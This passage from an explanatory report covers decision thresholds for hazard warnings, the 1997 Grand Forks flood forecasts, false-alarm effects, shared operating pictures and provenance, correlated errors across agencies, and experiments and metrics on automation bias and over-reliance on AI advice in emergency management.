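0.2 × ($2 million + 0.6 × $20 million) + 0.8 × $1.5 million = $4 million,

and the hospital should leave immediately. The answer depends on how long evacuation takes, which a weather model can't know.

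*Lead time* is the time between a prediction and the event, within which protective action must be finished. Later forecasts are more accurate on average, so there is a trade-off between lead time and accuracy, which Regnier and Harr describe in *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* uses historical storm tracks to estimate how many evacuations would be false alarms if officials accepted no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes. With typical evacuation times, the share is at least 76%, and in some places more than 90%.

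Better forecasts and faster evacuations should both lower these percentages. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) used official hurricane forecasts from 2014 to 2018 to estimate the benefit of needing less lead time. In some regions where decisions come 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six hours saved can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. A more accurate model such as DeepMind's could let a county decide later. More buses or a second road out of town would too, and they would help even when the forecast is wrong.

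### Who sets the threshold?

Suppose a flood product shows every agency a green light below 10% and a red one above it. In the example, the hospital would see green at 5%, when it should already act, and the road authority would see green at 8% with the underpass still open. At 15%, the school district would see red and might close when it should wait. The 10% threshold suits none of them, and whoever set it has decided, perhaps without realising it, how many needless closures are worth one prevented disaster.

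*A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, a draft paper by Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, demonstrates the problem using the UK Met Office's colour-coded rain warnings. It assigns points to the losses of two imaginary people, a householder and a forecaster. A green warning before very heavy rain counts as a loss of 100 points for each of them. A red warning before a nearly dry day counts as a loss of 40 points for the householder and 70 for the forecaster, whom it would embarrass. The paper then calculates which warning would minimise each person's average loss, using the same rain probabilities for both.

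The householder's rule produced a red warning for the three wettest of eight forecast categories, while the forecaster's rule never produced one. Under the forecaster's rule, 25% of very heavy rain fell during a green or yellow warning, compared with 3% under the householder's. The researchers invented the losses and used only two winters of data from one English county, so the percentages mean little. But both rules used identical forecasts, so the difference comes entirely from the losses.

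*On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (2016) found that the Met Office's tool issued fewer high-level warnings than the paper's system would for a typical user. The tool may therefore serve cautious users poorly, although human forecasters make the final decision. Economou and colleagues consider an agency "on shaky ground" if it can't put numbers on the losses and let outsiders examine them.

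Hospitals and road authorities could avoid the problem if each received the probability and set its own threshold in advance. An evacuation order is harder because it covers everyone in a zone. A family with a car and relatives on higher ground may lose only a night's sleep by leaving, while moving a frail patient may endanger them. Officials have to choose one threshold for both, but they can choose it before the storm and publish their reasons. They also need to compare plans across agencies. If the hospital's ambulances use the underpass, closing it at a probability of 0.5% may be sensible for the road authority but make the hospital's evacuation slower and more expensive.

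### Grand Forks, 1997

The Red River runs north between Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. On 27 February 1997, after heavy snow, the National Weather Service forecast that the river would crest that spring at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and at 49 feet if a normal amount did. It reached 54.35 feet, according to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*.

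*Service Delivery*, part of the National Weather Service's review of the flood, describes the 49-foot figure as close to a median, with about an even chance that the river would reach or exceed it. The river had reached or exceeded the corresponding figure in six of the 12 years for which the review compared outlooks with crests. But the agency published no probabilities, and many people read the outlook's two figures as a minimum and a maximum. Others took 49 feet as certain. Because 49 feet was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, which the city had survived, many people found the outlook reassuring.

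Repeating the 49-foot figure made it seem more certain than it was. On 3 April, the river model's predicted crest was well below 49 feet, but forecasters were reluctant to lower the outlook, according to the National Weather Service's timeline. A blizzard then brought one to three inches of precipitation and disrupted data collection. The agency kept citing 49 feet for another week while it assessed the storm's effects, so the public kept hearing the same number when forecasters had the most reason to doubt it.

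The first operational forecast, on 14 April, was for 50 feet, and forecasters raised it in steps to 54 feet by the evening of 18 April. Each time, people fighting the flood prepared to add "just one more foot" to the emergency levees, until they could no longer move resources to save critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. Levees failed on both sides of the river that day. According to the National Weather Service's *Executive Summary*, the flood caused $3.6 billion in damage in and around the two cities but did not directly cause any deaths.

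The late increases came mainly from errors in converting flow into height. Forecasters use a curve based on past measurements to estimate how high a given flow will raise the river. They had to extend the curve above the old record, and the extended curve gave levels that were too low.

The policy scholar Roger Pielke examined forecasts and responsibilities in the flood in *Who decides?* (1999). *El Niño Policy Issues*, from Oceanography in the 21st Century, quotes an analysis he based on interviews with local decision-makers in May 1997. Some of them thought the outlook could be off by one foot, while others thought it could be off by as much as six. Pielke concluded that the Weather Service should communicate uncertainty better but should not decide how much risk a community takes.

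With an explicit probability, the cities could have applied the cost-loss rule. Even a 1% chance of losing $3.6 billion would have justified spending up to $36 million on measures that prevented the loss. The cities might not have spent the money, though, and higher levees might not have held. When the agency's reviewers asked users what they wanted, some preferred a single best estimate, and others wanted a range but would use only its highest value. Always planning for the highest value means acting even when the probability of loss is very low, however expensive the protection.

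A range can also be wrong. In 2013, the Weather Service issued a probabilistic outlook of 38 to 42 feet for Fargo-Moorhead, on the same river. Gunderson (2013), in *Myriad factors led to off-base Fargo-Moorhead flood predictions*, described the flood as perhaps one of the most over-predicted.

### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

The *positive predictive value* of a warning system is the share of its alerts that turn out to be true. Low thresholds reduce it. If the hospital evacuates whenever a calibrated forecast gives a 15% probability, 85% of those evacuations will prove unnecessary, though each will have been the right decision. Staff or residents may then conclude that the warnings are worthless, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*.

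The most worrying evidence comes from the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, who compared tornado casualties across US areas with different false alarm rates. They found strong statistical evidence that more false alarms in an area's recent past increase deaths and injuries, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The comparison doesn't show directly that the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.

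An experiment came closer to showing this. Participants decided whether to salt roads on cold nights, some with advice from a decision aid. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that those who received advice trusted the forecasts less and were less likely to follow the advice when 38 of 56 salting recommendations (68%) were false alarms than when 29 of 45 (64%) were. The effect was moderate, but the difference between the two false alarm rates was also moderate.

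*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took protective action after tornado warnings. Residents' beliefs about the ratio were unrelated to the real figure, and they overestimated how accurate warnings were. Those who believed false alarms were more common were somewhat more likely to take shelter. People can hardly lose trust because of a false alarm rate they haven't noticed, although the behaviour they report may not match what they do when a tornado is close.

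Feedback may explain the difference. Participants in the road-salting experiment made the same decision repeatedly and could see how often the advice had been wrong, whereas a resident hears a tornado warning only occasionally and may never learn whether a tornado touched down nearby. If feedback is the reason, the cry-wolf effect should be stronger among dispatchers and duty officers, who see many alerts and their outcomes, than among the public. No study described here tested this directly.

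UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) notes that warnings with many false alarms become less effective at prompting early action, but advises that agencies can reduce scepticism by being open about false alarms.

An agency can account for lost trust by including the further damage D that each false alarm does, which raises the threshold from C/L to (C + D)/(L + D). For the hospital, damage of $1 million per false alarm would raise the threshold from 5% to about 7%. The damage would have to reach about $4.7 million before staying put became the better choice at a 15% probability. When the possible loss is very large, lost trust is therefore rarely a good reason to withhold a warning, though it is a good reason to avoid careless alerts.

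Ardid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014. They estimate that acting on their model's forecasts would have reduced losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms. The estimate was made afterwards for one eruption, and it holds only if hikers would still have obeyed a closure after those false alarms.

### Lives and political blame

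Many people object that a threshold based on costs puts a price on human life. The objection matters in practice because official values differ widely. Ardid and colleagues cite $2.7 million per life in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. Suppose that closing a mountain trail costs $500,000 and that an eruption would kill ten hikers. The threshold for closing the trail is then about 1.9% with the New Zealand value and 0.4% with the American one. At a 1% chance of eruption, officials would close the trail only if they used the American value.

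The usual reply is that officials set a price even when they refuse to name one. An official who would order a $2 million evacuation at a 10% risk but not at 5% has implicitly valued what it protects at between $20 million and $40 million. A county commissioner could also set a threshold without valuing a life in dollars, using a method Richardson describes. The commissioner compares an outcome that is certain, such as an evacuation, with a gamble between no harm and disaster. The threshold is the chance of disaster at which the two seem equally bad.

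The argument from average losses is partly convincing, but it ignores who bears the loss. Ten small harms spread across a city can produce the same average as one large harm to a single family. The argument is also most persuasive for decisions that recur. Ardid and colleagues accept that many false alarms make economic sense only over a long enough period, and an elected official may face only one major flood in a career.

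An official may also expect more political blame for a needless evacuation than for a flood that was forecast as unlikely, or the reverse. Either expectation moves the probability at which the official acts away from the one that residents' own losses would justify, much as the imaginary forecaster issued no red warnings for fear of embarrassment. *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction and decision* (Wahl, 2007) identifies responsibility for using forecasts and the trade-off between certainty and missed events as ethical issues in the Grand Forks flood. If officials agree on a threshold and publish it before the season, they have some protection from blame, and residents can object to the balance of risks before anyone has to act on it.

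## What happens to a prediction in a picture that many agencies share?

A hospital that should evacuate at a 5% chance of flooding and a school district that should close at 25% can use the same forecast if both see the probability. On a common operating picture, they may see only a blue area on a map, next to road closures, gauge readings and emergency calls. Software processes the forecast several times before it appears on that map, and any of those steps can remove information that one of the agencies needs.

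### From feed to map

Suppose that at 2 p.m. a county's shared map contains the following records about River Road, an invented street near a river.

| | Gauge | Resident's call | Flood model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | Observed | Reported | Predicted |
| Content | River one foot below the road | Water on the road | 30% chance of water on the road |
| Time of the latest data | 1:45 p.m. | 1:20 p.m. | 6 a.m. |
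| Time it describes | 1:45 p.m. | 1:20 p.m. | 6 p.m. |
| Time it arrived | 1:50 p.m. | 1:25 p.m. | 12:30 p.m. |

The software first collects these feeds. If it keeps only the arrival time, the prediction for the evening looks like a report of water at lunchtime, and nobody can see that its data are eight hours old. The delay in this example is about the same as for DeepMind's hurricane forecasts.

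Next, the software matches records that seem to concern the same place and event. It may link the resident's call to the predicted flood because they overlap on the map. But the gauge shows that the river is still below the road, and the water the resident reported could have come from a blocked drain. Once the software has linked the call to the prediction, the call seems to confirm a river flood that hasn't happened.

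The software then merges the linked records into one layer called "flooded area". To draw its edge, someone has to choose the minimum chance of flooding a place must have to be included. If the minimum is 50%, River Road is outside the line and looks safe, but if it is 10%, the road is inside and looks flooded. No single line can suit every agency.

People look first at the places ranked highest. A system that gives priority to places with several reports will put River Road near the top. Residents of a street where the phone network has failed can't call, so their street will fall down the list, although they may be in more danger.

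If a drone photographed half of a flood's edge and a model predicted the other half, software that draws the whole edge as one continuous blue line makes both halves look equally certain. A legend can explain the difference, but the legend is lost when someone pastes a screenshot of just the map into a briefing.

A prediction on a shared map can also seem to be confirmed by actions that were based on it. A police supervisor sees that River Road is blue on the map and closes it, and the closure is added to the shared picture as a police report. An official in the next county then sees a predicted flood, a resident's call and a police closure. These look like three separate sources, but the police acted on the map. None of the research described here documents a real case in which responders mistook a modelled flood edge for an observed one, so it is unclear how often this happens.

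The main safeguard is *provenance*, the record of where a piece of information came from and whether someone observed, reported or predicted it. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), recommends that tools give users this kind of background, which might include a chain of custody showing who has altered the data. It also lists questions to settle before using a prediction, such as where it is valid, how reliable it is and how often it needs updating. On River Road, preserving provenance would mean keeping every row of the table attached to the flood edge through every merge and copy.

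Provenance, the record of where a prediction came from, lets an official notice that the "flood" on River Road is a 30% chance of flooding at 6 p.m. and send someone to look. Even a complete record can't show that the prediction is right.

### A store of facts or a place to negotiate

Agencies can disagree about what to do with a piece of information even when they know exactly where it came from. In *The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking*, Wolbers and Boersma (2013) contrast two views of a shared picture. The first treats it as an *information warehouse*, a store of facts from which each agency takes what it needs and which everyone interprets the same way. Wolbers and Boersma see this view in US incident management guidance, under which people at the scene and elsewhere should have the same information. They favour the second view, which treats the picture as a *trading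 zone* where agencies with different training and duties negotiate what the information means and what each of them will do.

There are good reasons to hold the warehouse view. During the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, fire commanders on the ground lacked information about the burning towers while police helicopter crews were filming them. The commanders needed that footage, and nothing about it had to be negotiated.

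The case for the trading zone comes from ten Dutch exercises in which police, fire, medical and municipal officers met in a field command centre. Wolbers and Boersma recorded the conversations and interviewed eight of the officers afterwards. In one exercise, a man had opened the gas valve on his oven in a block of flats. The fire officer wanted to clear everything within 500 metres because he remembered how far debris had flown in an explosion in Amsterdam. But that circle contained a school, a construction site and a railway, and the police did not have enough people to control it. The officers also discovered that the Amsterdam site had been much more open, while here other buildings would stop much of the debris. In a similar exercise a day later, a police officer with expertise in explosives estimated that a gas explosion would cause damage only within 25 to 50 metres, and the team chose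 a radius of 100 metres, which covers one twenty-fifth of the area of the 500-metre circle.

An AI system built as a warehouse would calculate one radius and send the same circle to every screen. The agencies would all read it the same way, but they wouldn't learn that it depended on an assumption about the buildings or that the police could not enforce it. A system built as a trading zone would show the radius under each assumption, along with the roads the police would have to close.

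A second exercise shows how a question that matters to one agency can be left out of the shared picture. In it, a gunman was holding a class hostage, and the medical officer asked how old the pupils were because "twelve or seventeen years old makes a lot of difference to me". Hospitals need paediatric staff and different doses for younger children. The police officer didn't know, and the conversation turned to how many pupils were still in the building, which the other services needed to know. The medical officer didn't pursue the question. An AI summary of that meeting might well include the number of pupils, 27, and leave out the unanswered question about their ages, because most of the discussion was about the number.

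Officers can also accept the same fact and draw opposite conclusions from it. In a third exercise, toxic gas from a grounded ship was drifting over a fishing boat with injured passengers and ambulance crews on board. The fire officer ordered a screen of water to hold back the gas and thought this gave the rescuers enough time. The medical officer thought everyone had to leave the boat at once, before the screen failed, even if the injured had not been sorted by urgency. She expected at least 60 casualties to reach the harbour together. A map marked "water screen in place" would have been correct, but an official could easily have taken it to mean the problem was solved.

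Wolbers and Boersma chose these exercises because the conversations were especially rich, so the exercises do not show how common such misunderstandings are. Participants in an exercise also do not face the consequences of a bad decision. However, official reports on real incidents describe similar disputes, including one between police and fire officers over when to block a smoky highway during a heath fire in 2010. Wolbers and Boersma recommend reserving time in command meetings for officers to explain what the information means for their own work. They argue that this saves time later, which is plausible, but they did not compare teams with and without this practice.

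Some information, such as a gauge reading or the wind direction, belongs in a shared store because agencies gain nothing by negotiating over it. AI that collects such facts faster helps all of them. An evacuation radius or a 30% chance of flooding means different things to different agencies, depending on what each can do and what it stands to lose. A map draws both kinds of information in the same way, which is dangerous because it can hide this difference.

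### What emergency managers asked for

Betzsold and colleagues describe three exercises that PNNL ran in 2025 for the US Department of Homeland Security to find out what emergency managers want from future operations centres. People from fire services, police, utilities, hospitals and universities also took part.

| Place and date | Theme | Examples of the tools participants designed |
|---|---|---|
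| Nashua, New Hampshire, 18 March | Artificial intelligence | Dashboard for checking data, tool for combining many sources |
| Boulder, Colorado, 8 April | Information sharing | Real-time shared picture, digital twin covering several jurisdictions |
| Seattle, Washington, 30 April | Work with private and community partners | Automatic drafts of public alerts, decision simulation for residents |

Participants first listed their most serious problems. They then chose cards that described what a technology could do, what it would look like and how people would control it, and they had to argue for each choice. Finally, they discussed how the tool might help, fail or be misused. They produced 13 profiles of imagined technologies, two of them incomplete because time ran out.

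Nobody built or tested any of these tools, and the exercises concerned mitigation (reducing harm from future disasters) rather than live response. They are therefore evidence of what emergency managers want and fear, but not of whether a shared AI picture would improve decisions. PNNL chose the host cities partly for their leadership in the field, so a county with one emergency official might have asked for something simpler.

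The shared picture designed in Boulder would combine live data on a map that agencies could open on different devices. Participants expected it to help most just after an operations centre opens, when staff are trying to catch up. They wanted to know which data went into it and how those data affected the results. The picture would also have to support decisions when information was conflicting, incomplete, false or missing, which is much harder than mapping good data well.

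Sales demonstrations seldom test this requirement. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the International Association of Emergency Managers, warned that they often use controlled scenarios and clean data (Daftari, 2026, *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response*). A new shared picture will usually have to draw on old systems. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) estimated that rebuilding parts of its crisis management system would take two to three years and cost $16 million to $25 million, so it moved the system to an existing commercial service. A probability or time stamp can be lost at any link between old systems if the receiving system has no field for it.

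The other Boulder design was a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of real things such as roads, power lines and hospitals, which users can test without disturbing the originals. This one would simulate how a failure in one jurisdiction leads to failures in others. A planner could flood a substation in the simulation and see which hospitals lose power, including those across the county line. Participants worried that users without enough training would not understand how the simulation worked or what data it used, and that leaked worst-case results could frighten the public. They also pointed out that attackers who gained access would learn the weak points in critical infrastructure.

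A twin's predictions become less certain with each step. Suppose a flood has a 70% chance of reaching a substation, the substation then has a 70% chance of failing, and its failure has a 70% chance of cutting power to a hospital. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, but a twin that displays the most likely result at each step would show the hospital without power. That display does little harm in a planning exercise, where everyone knows the disaster is imaginary. If the same output enters a live operating picture without a label, an ambulance dispatcher may send patients elsewhere unnecessarily.

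The exercises left unresolved an important disagreement over whether users should search for information or have it sent to them. The profile of a shared risk database calls for users to search, because a stream of notifications would overwhelm them. The profile of the alerting tool calls for information to be sent to users, as does the report's conclusion, in which technology selects what is most relevant. Searching suits planners, who have time for it, while alerts suit duty officers, who can't search for a danger they don't know about. But a system that selects what to send also leaves information out, so officials need to be able to see what it ranked lower.

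In PNNL's later summary of the research programme, Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025) report that emergency managers want a system that combines live data, maps and AI and is available to every state and local government. They envisage a national network for sharing data. This would help agencies that now work from almost nothing, but it would also make many more agencies depend on the same information, so any mistake in it could affect them all.

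### When every agency copies the same error

Suppose that three agencies each miss a danger 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss the same danger is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Suppose three agencies each miss 20% of dangers. If their errors are independent, all three would miss the same 8 out of 1,000 dangers. If they copy one feed, they would all miss the same 200. Each agency is right equally often in both cases, so testing one agency at a time would not reveal the difference.

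Real agencies are usually somewhere between these extremes, but even a small shared weakness removes most of the protection. Suppose an error in a common elevation map makes all three agencies miss the same 5% of dangers, and their remaining misses are independent. If each agency still misses 20% of dangers overall, all three miss the same danger about 5.4% of the time, almost seven times the 0.8% for fully independent agencies.

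Independent sources can also produce more false alarms. Suppose each agency also raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where there is no danger. The results then depend on how many agencies must raise an alarm before officials act.

| Officials act if | Dangers missed, independent sources | False alarms, independent sources | Dangers missed, one feed | False alarms, one feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
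| Any agency sees a danger | 0.8% | 27.1% | 20% | 10% |
| At least two agencies do | 10.4% | 2.8% | 20% | 10% |
| All three agencies do | 48.8% | 0.1% | 20% | 10% |

When three agencies have independent sources, officials can decide how many warnings to require before acting, depending on the stakes. They might act on any one warning of a dam failure and accept the false alarms, but wait for two before ordering a costly evacuation. Requiring two of the three agencies to agree leads to fewer false alarms and fewer missed events than relying on a single feed. If all three agencies use the same feed, the rule makes no difference because the second and third agencies add no information.

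Copies also make a warning look more certain than it is. Suppose the chance of a flood is 15% before any warning. Each agency detects 80% of real floods and raises a false alarm in 10% of other cases, so each independent warning multiplies the odds of a flood by eight. The chance rises to about 59% after one warning and about 99% after three independent ones. If all three agencies copied one feed, the chance is still only about 59%, but an official who counts three confirmations will believe that the flood is almost certain. This is why it is useful to record that the police closed River Road because of the map.

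Automatic sharing delivers information sooner, but it can also send an error to every agency before anyone has checked it. *What to Automate, When, and Why?* (Dert, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model of crisis teams in which automating the collection, analysis and sharing of information affects delay, reliability and trust. The researchers tested the idea in a minimal computer simulation, which may help others decide which arrangements to try with real teams but does not measure how officials behave.

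Agencies should still share the best available forecast, because a county that replaces an excellent shared model with three poor ones may well miss more floods. They should also keep some sources that do not depend on the shared forecast, such as a local gauge, a physics-based model or a crew at the river.

### Do groups catch AI errors?

Experiments so far give little evidence that having many people in an operations centre makes it more likely that somebody will notice a mistake on the map. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with individuals when both worked with an automated aid. Crews were as likely as individuals to make *omission errors*, failing to act because the system gave no alert, and *commission errors*, acting on a wrong output.

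*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 144 students worked on a simulated flight, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 two-person crews. They had to keep the aircraft on target, watch a set of gauges and press a button at certain points on a map. An automated aid signalled when to respond, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

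Crews and individuals made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible errors of each kind, with no significant difference between the two groups. They therefore missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If the two members of a crew had watched independently, and either could have raised the alarm, crews would have missed only about 10%. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a second person, but it would probably have detected one that large.

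The co-pilots may have been less useful because they also had multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons. That is a limitation of the experiment, but it resembles an operations centre, where the second person looking at the map has another job. A companion study with pilots as participants found that the bias persisted in two-person crews, though it had no solo group for comparison.

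Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. Participants trained about automation bias made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 among those who received the usual training. But this training did not reduce omission errors, probably because people can check a wrong instruction but have no cue to look for an event the aid missed. On a shared map, the equivalent of a missed event is a street that is flooding but still appears dry.

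Groups can rely on AI more than individuals do. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment algorithm. Some participants decided alone, while others discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. The groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were not significantly more accurate.

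Similar overall accuracy can conceal a difference that matters in an emergency. In this invented example, the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100:

| | Follows the AI when it is right | Rejects the AI when it is wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 |
| Group | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

The group makes as many correct decisions as the individual but catches only half as many of the AI's errors. Leaving the decision to the group is therefore more dangerous if the AI's errors include its predictions for the worst floods.

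In the chat logs, participants used the AI's prediction as a starting point for their own opinions and sometimes let it break the tie when they disagreed, which may explain why groups relied on it. An operations centre could easily do the same if the fire and police representatives disagreed about a road and the map showed it as flooded. One advantage of groups was that they felt more confident when they overruled a wrong prediction. That confidence could help an official defend an unpopular decision, but only if the group had noticed the error.

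Chiang and colleagues found that groups with more varied thinking styles relied on the AI less but were no more accurate. Relying on an AI less improves accuracy only if people reject its incorrect predictions.

Some teams appoint a *devil's advocate* to argue against the favoured option. A language model could play this part, but it could talk a group out of correctly rejecting the AI's advice if it always challenged the majority, or make people doubt good warnings if it always challenged the AI. It could still be useful for prompting the team to check how old the data are or which assumption would change the answer, but if it works from the same shared map, it has no new evidence about the flood.

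Students on a simulated flight and online participants judging defendants differ greatly from experienced officials in a flood, perhaps most importantly in the information they had. In both experiments, the people working together saw the same evidence, so adding another person did not add another source. An operations centre can bring together people with separate sources. A public works officer may have a crew near River Road, and a hospital representative may know that ambulances are still driving along it. Phoning either of them would test the prediction better than having another official look at the same blue area.

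## What is over-reliance, and how is it measured?

*Over-reliance* means following AI advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. An official who closes River Road because of a mistaken flood forecast has over-relied on it. It would be under-reliance if the official had lost faith in the forecasts and left the road open before a correctly predicted flood.

Each failure has contributed to deaths in military operations. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which three people died. The Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification had failed, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the combat system of the warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output and shot it down, according to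 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also follow advice for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload. Raees and Papangelis (2026) add in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. A duty officer working alone at night, with one flood forecast and no hydrologist to phone, is in that position.

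What people say about a system can also differ from how they use it. In a study described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), researchers reminded airline-style crews before a simulated flight that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots still shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs of fire.

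Over-reliance includes commission and omission errors. Commission errors are easier to study because the wrong advice and the response to it both leave a record. An official who misses a flood that the AI also missed might have missed it without the AI, so researchers need a comparison group that works without AI to attribute omissions to it.

### The experiment with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made this comparison with 80 students. The students did the same simulated flying task as in the later experiment on crews and individuals. Half had an automated aid, which they knew could fail, and half had only the gauges and the map. Of 100 events, the aid gave correct instructions for 88, no instructions for six and wrong instructions for six.

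Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The table gives the average number of correct responses, calculated from the scores in Skitka's report to NASA.

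| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aided students did better overall than the unaided ones because the aid was right so often. The published summary's claim that the unaided students did better is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Someone who followed the aid blindly would have scored 88. The aided students scored less than one point higher than that, even though they also had a faultless set of instruments.

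Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on what the 12 failures are. For a county, five extra correct responses to minor road closures would not make up for one missed levee breach.

The students relied too heavily on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It detected 94% of events, but they estimated that it detected about 81%. If researchers had only given them a questionnaire about its reliability, the students would have seemed to trust it too little.

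### Why people follow wrong advice

The simplest explanation is that people save effort, because accepting an instruction takes almost no work compared with checking it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier reviews in which people relied on automation more when its output was harder to verify. But Skitka's students reported as much effort and difficulty with the aid as without it, so if it saved them effort, they did not notice. They were also no better at keeping the aircraft on target, which suggests they did not put any saved effort into that task.

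Another explanation, according to Aviation Today, is that people may treat a computer as an authority that knows more than they do, or as a colleague who shares responsibility for the task. In the student experiment, those who said the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both types. But they answered after the flights, so some may have been rationalizing their mistakes rather than reporting what caused them.

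A third possibility is that people's attention is elsewhere. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts did so as well as novices, and simple practice did not correct it. An emergency manager who is arranging a shelter by phone may miss a gauge reading without having decided to trust the flood map.

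These explanations can all be true at once, and time pressure could strengthen each of them, but they call for different remedies. Someone who never looked at the gauge needs a reason to look, while someone who saw the reading but assumed the computer was more reliable needs to know why the gauge deserves more weight.

### Scoring 100 decisions

Suppose a responder makes 100 decisions in an exercise, each with two options, and sees the AI's recommendation before giving a final answer. The AI is right 80 times.

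| | Responder follows the AI | Responder rejects the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| AI wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The over-reliance rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The under-reliance rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The responder gets 72 + 6 = 78 decisions right, while the AI alone would have got 80, because the responder corrected six of the AI's mistakes but wrongly overrode eight of its correct answers.

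An agency that recorded only how often the responder agreed with the AI would see a figure of 86%. That figure is compatible with very different results:

| Follows the AI when it is right | Follows the AI when it is wrong | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86% | 94 |
| 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 86% | 78 |
| 66 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 86% | 66 |

All three responders might also give the same answer on a trust questionnaire, because the difference between them lies in *which* recommendations they followed.

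The number of correct decisions isn't enough to measure over-reliance either. A responder who follows the AI in 60 of the 80 cases where it is right, and in 2 of the 20 where it is wrong, also makes 78 correct decisions. Their over-reliance rate is 10% and their under-reliance rate is 25%, so training them to be more sceptical would probably make their decisions worse.

When AI advice is a number rather than a choice, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is how far people move from their own estimate toward the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a hydrologist expects a crest of 40 feet, sees an AI forecast of 44 and settles on 43, the weight is 0.75. If the river then crests at 41 feet, a weight of 0.25 would have given the correct estimate. The weight measures how much the advice influenced the hydrologist, but not whether that much influence was justified.

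### What counts as over-reliance?

Researchers disagree about whether the responder in the example over-relied on the AI in all 14 cases. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the traditional measure, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten used an approach introduced in 2023 that also takes account of what people thought before they saw the advice.

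Suppose the responder had written down an answer first, with these results:

| Own first answer | AI | Final answer | Cases | Traditional label | Label using the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | None |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
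| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Over-reliance | None |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |

In eight of the 14 supposed cases of over-reliance, the responder had already chosen the wrong answer. In the other six, the responder switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The newer approach therefore ignores cases in which the responder and the AI agreed from the start and calculates two rates from the rest. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of initial mistakes that the responder corrected when the AI was right, here 12 of 20, or 60%. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of initially right answers that the responder kept when the AI was wrong, here 6 of 12, or 50%.

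This separates the AI's influence from coincidence, but it gives no label to the eight cases where the AI repeated an official's mistake. The advice may still have done harm in those cases. An official whose mistake is repeated may become more confident and stop looking for other evidence, which matters in an emergency.

Two of the 22 studies used a *dominance* approach, which does label such cases. It distinguishes between the technology's beneficial and detrimental influence in every possible combination.

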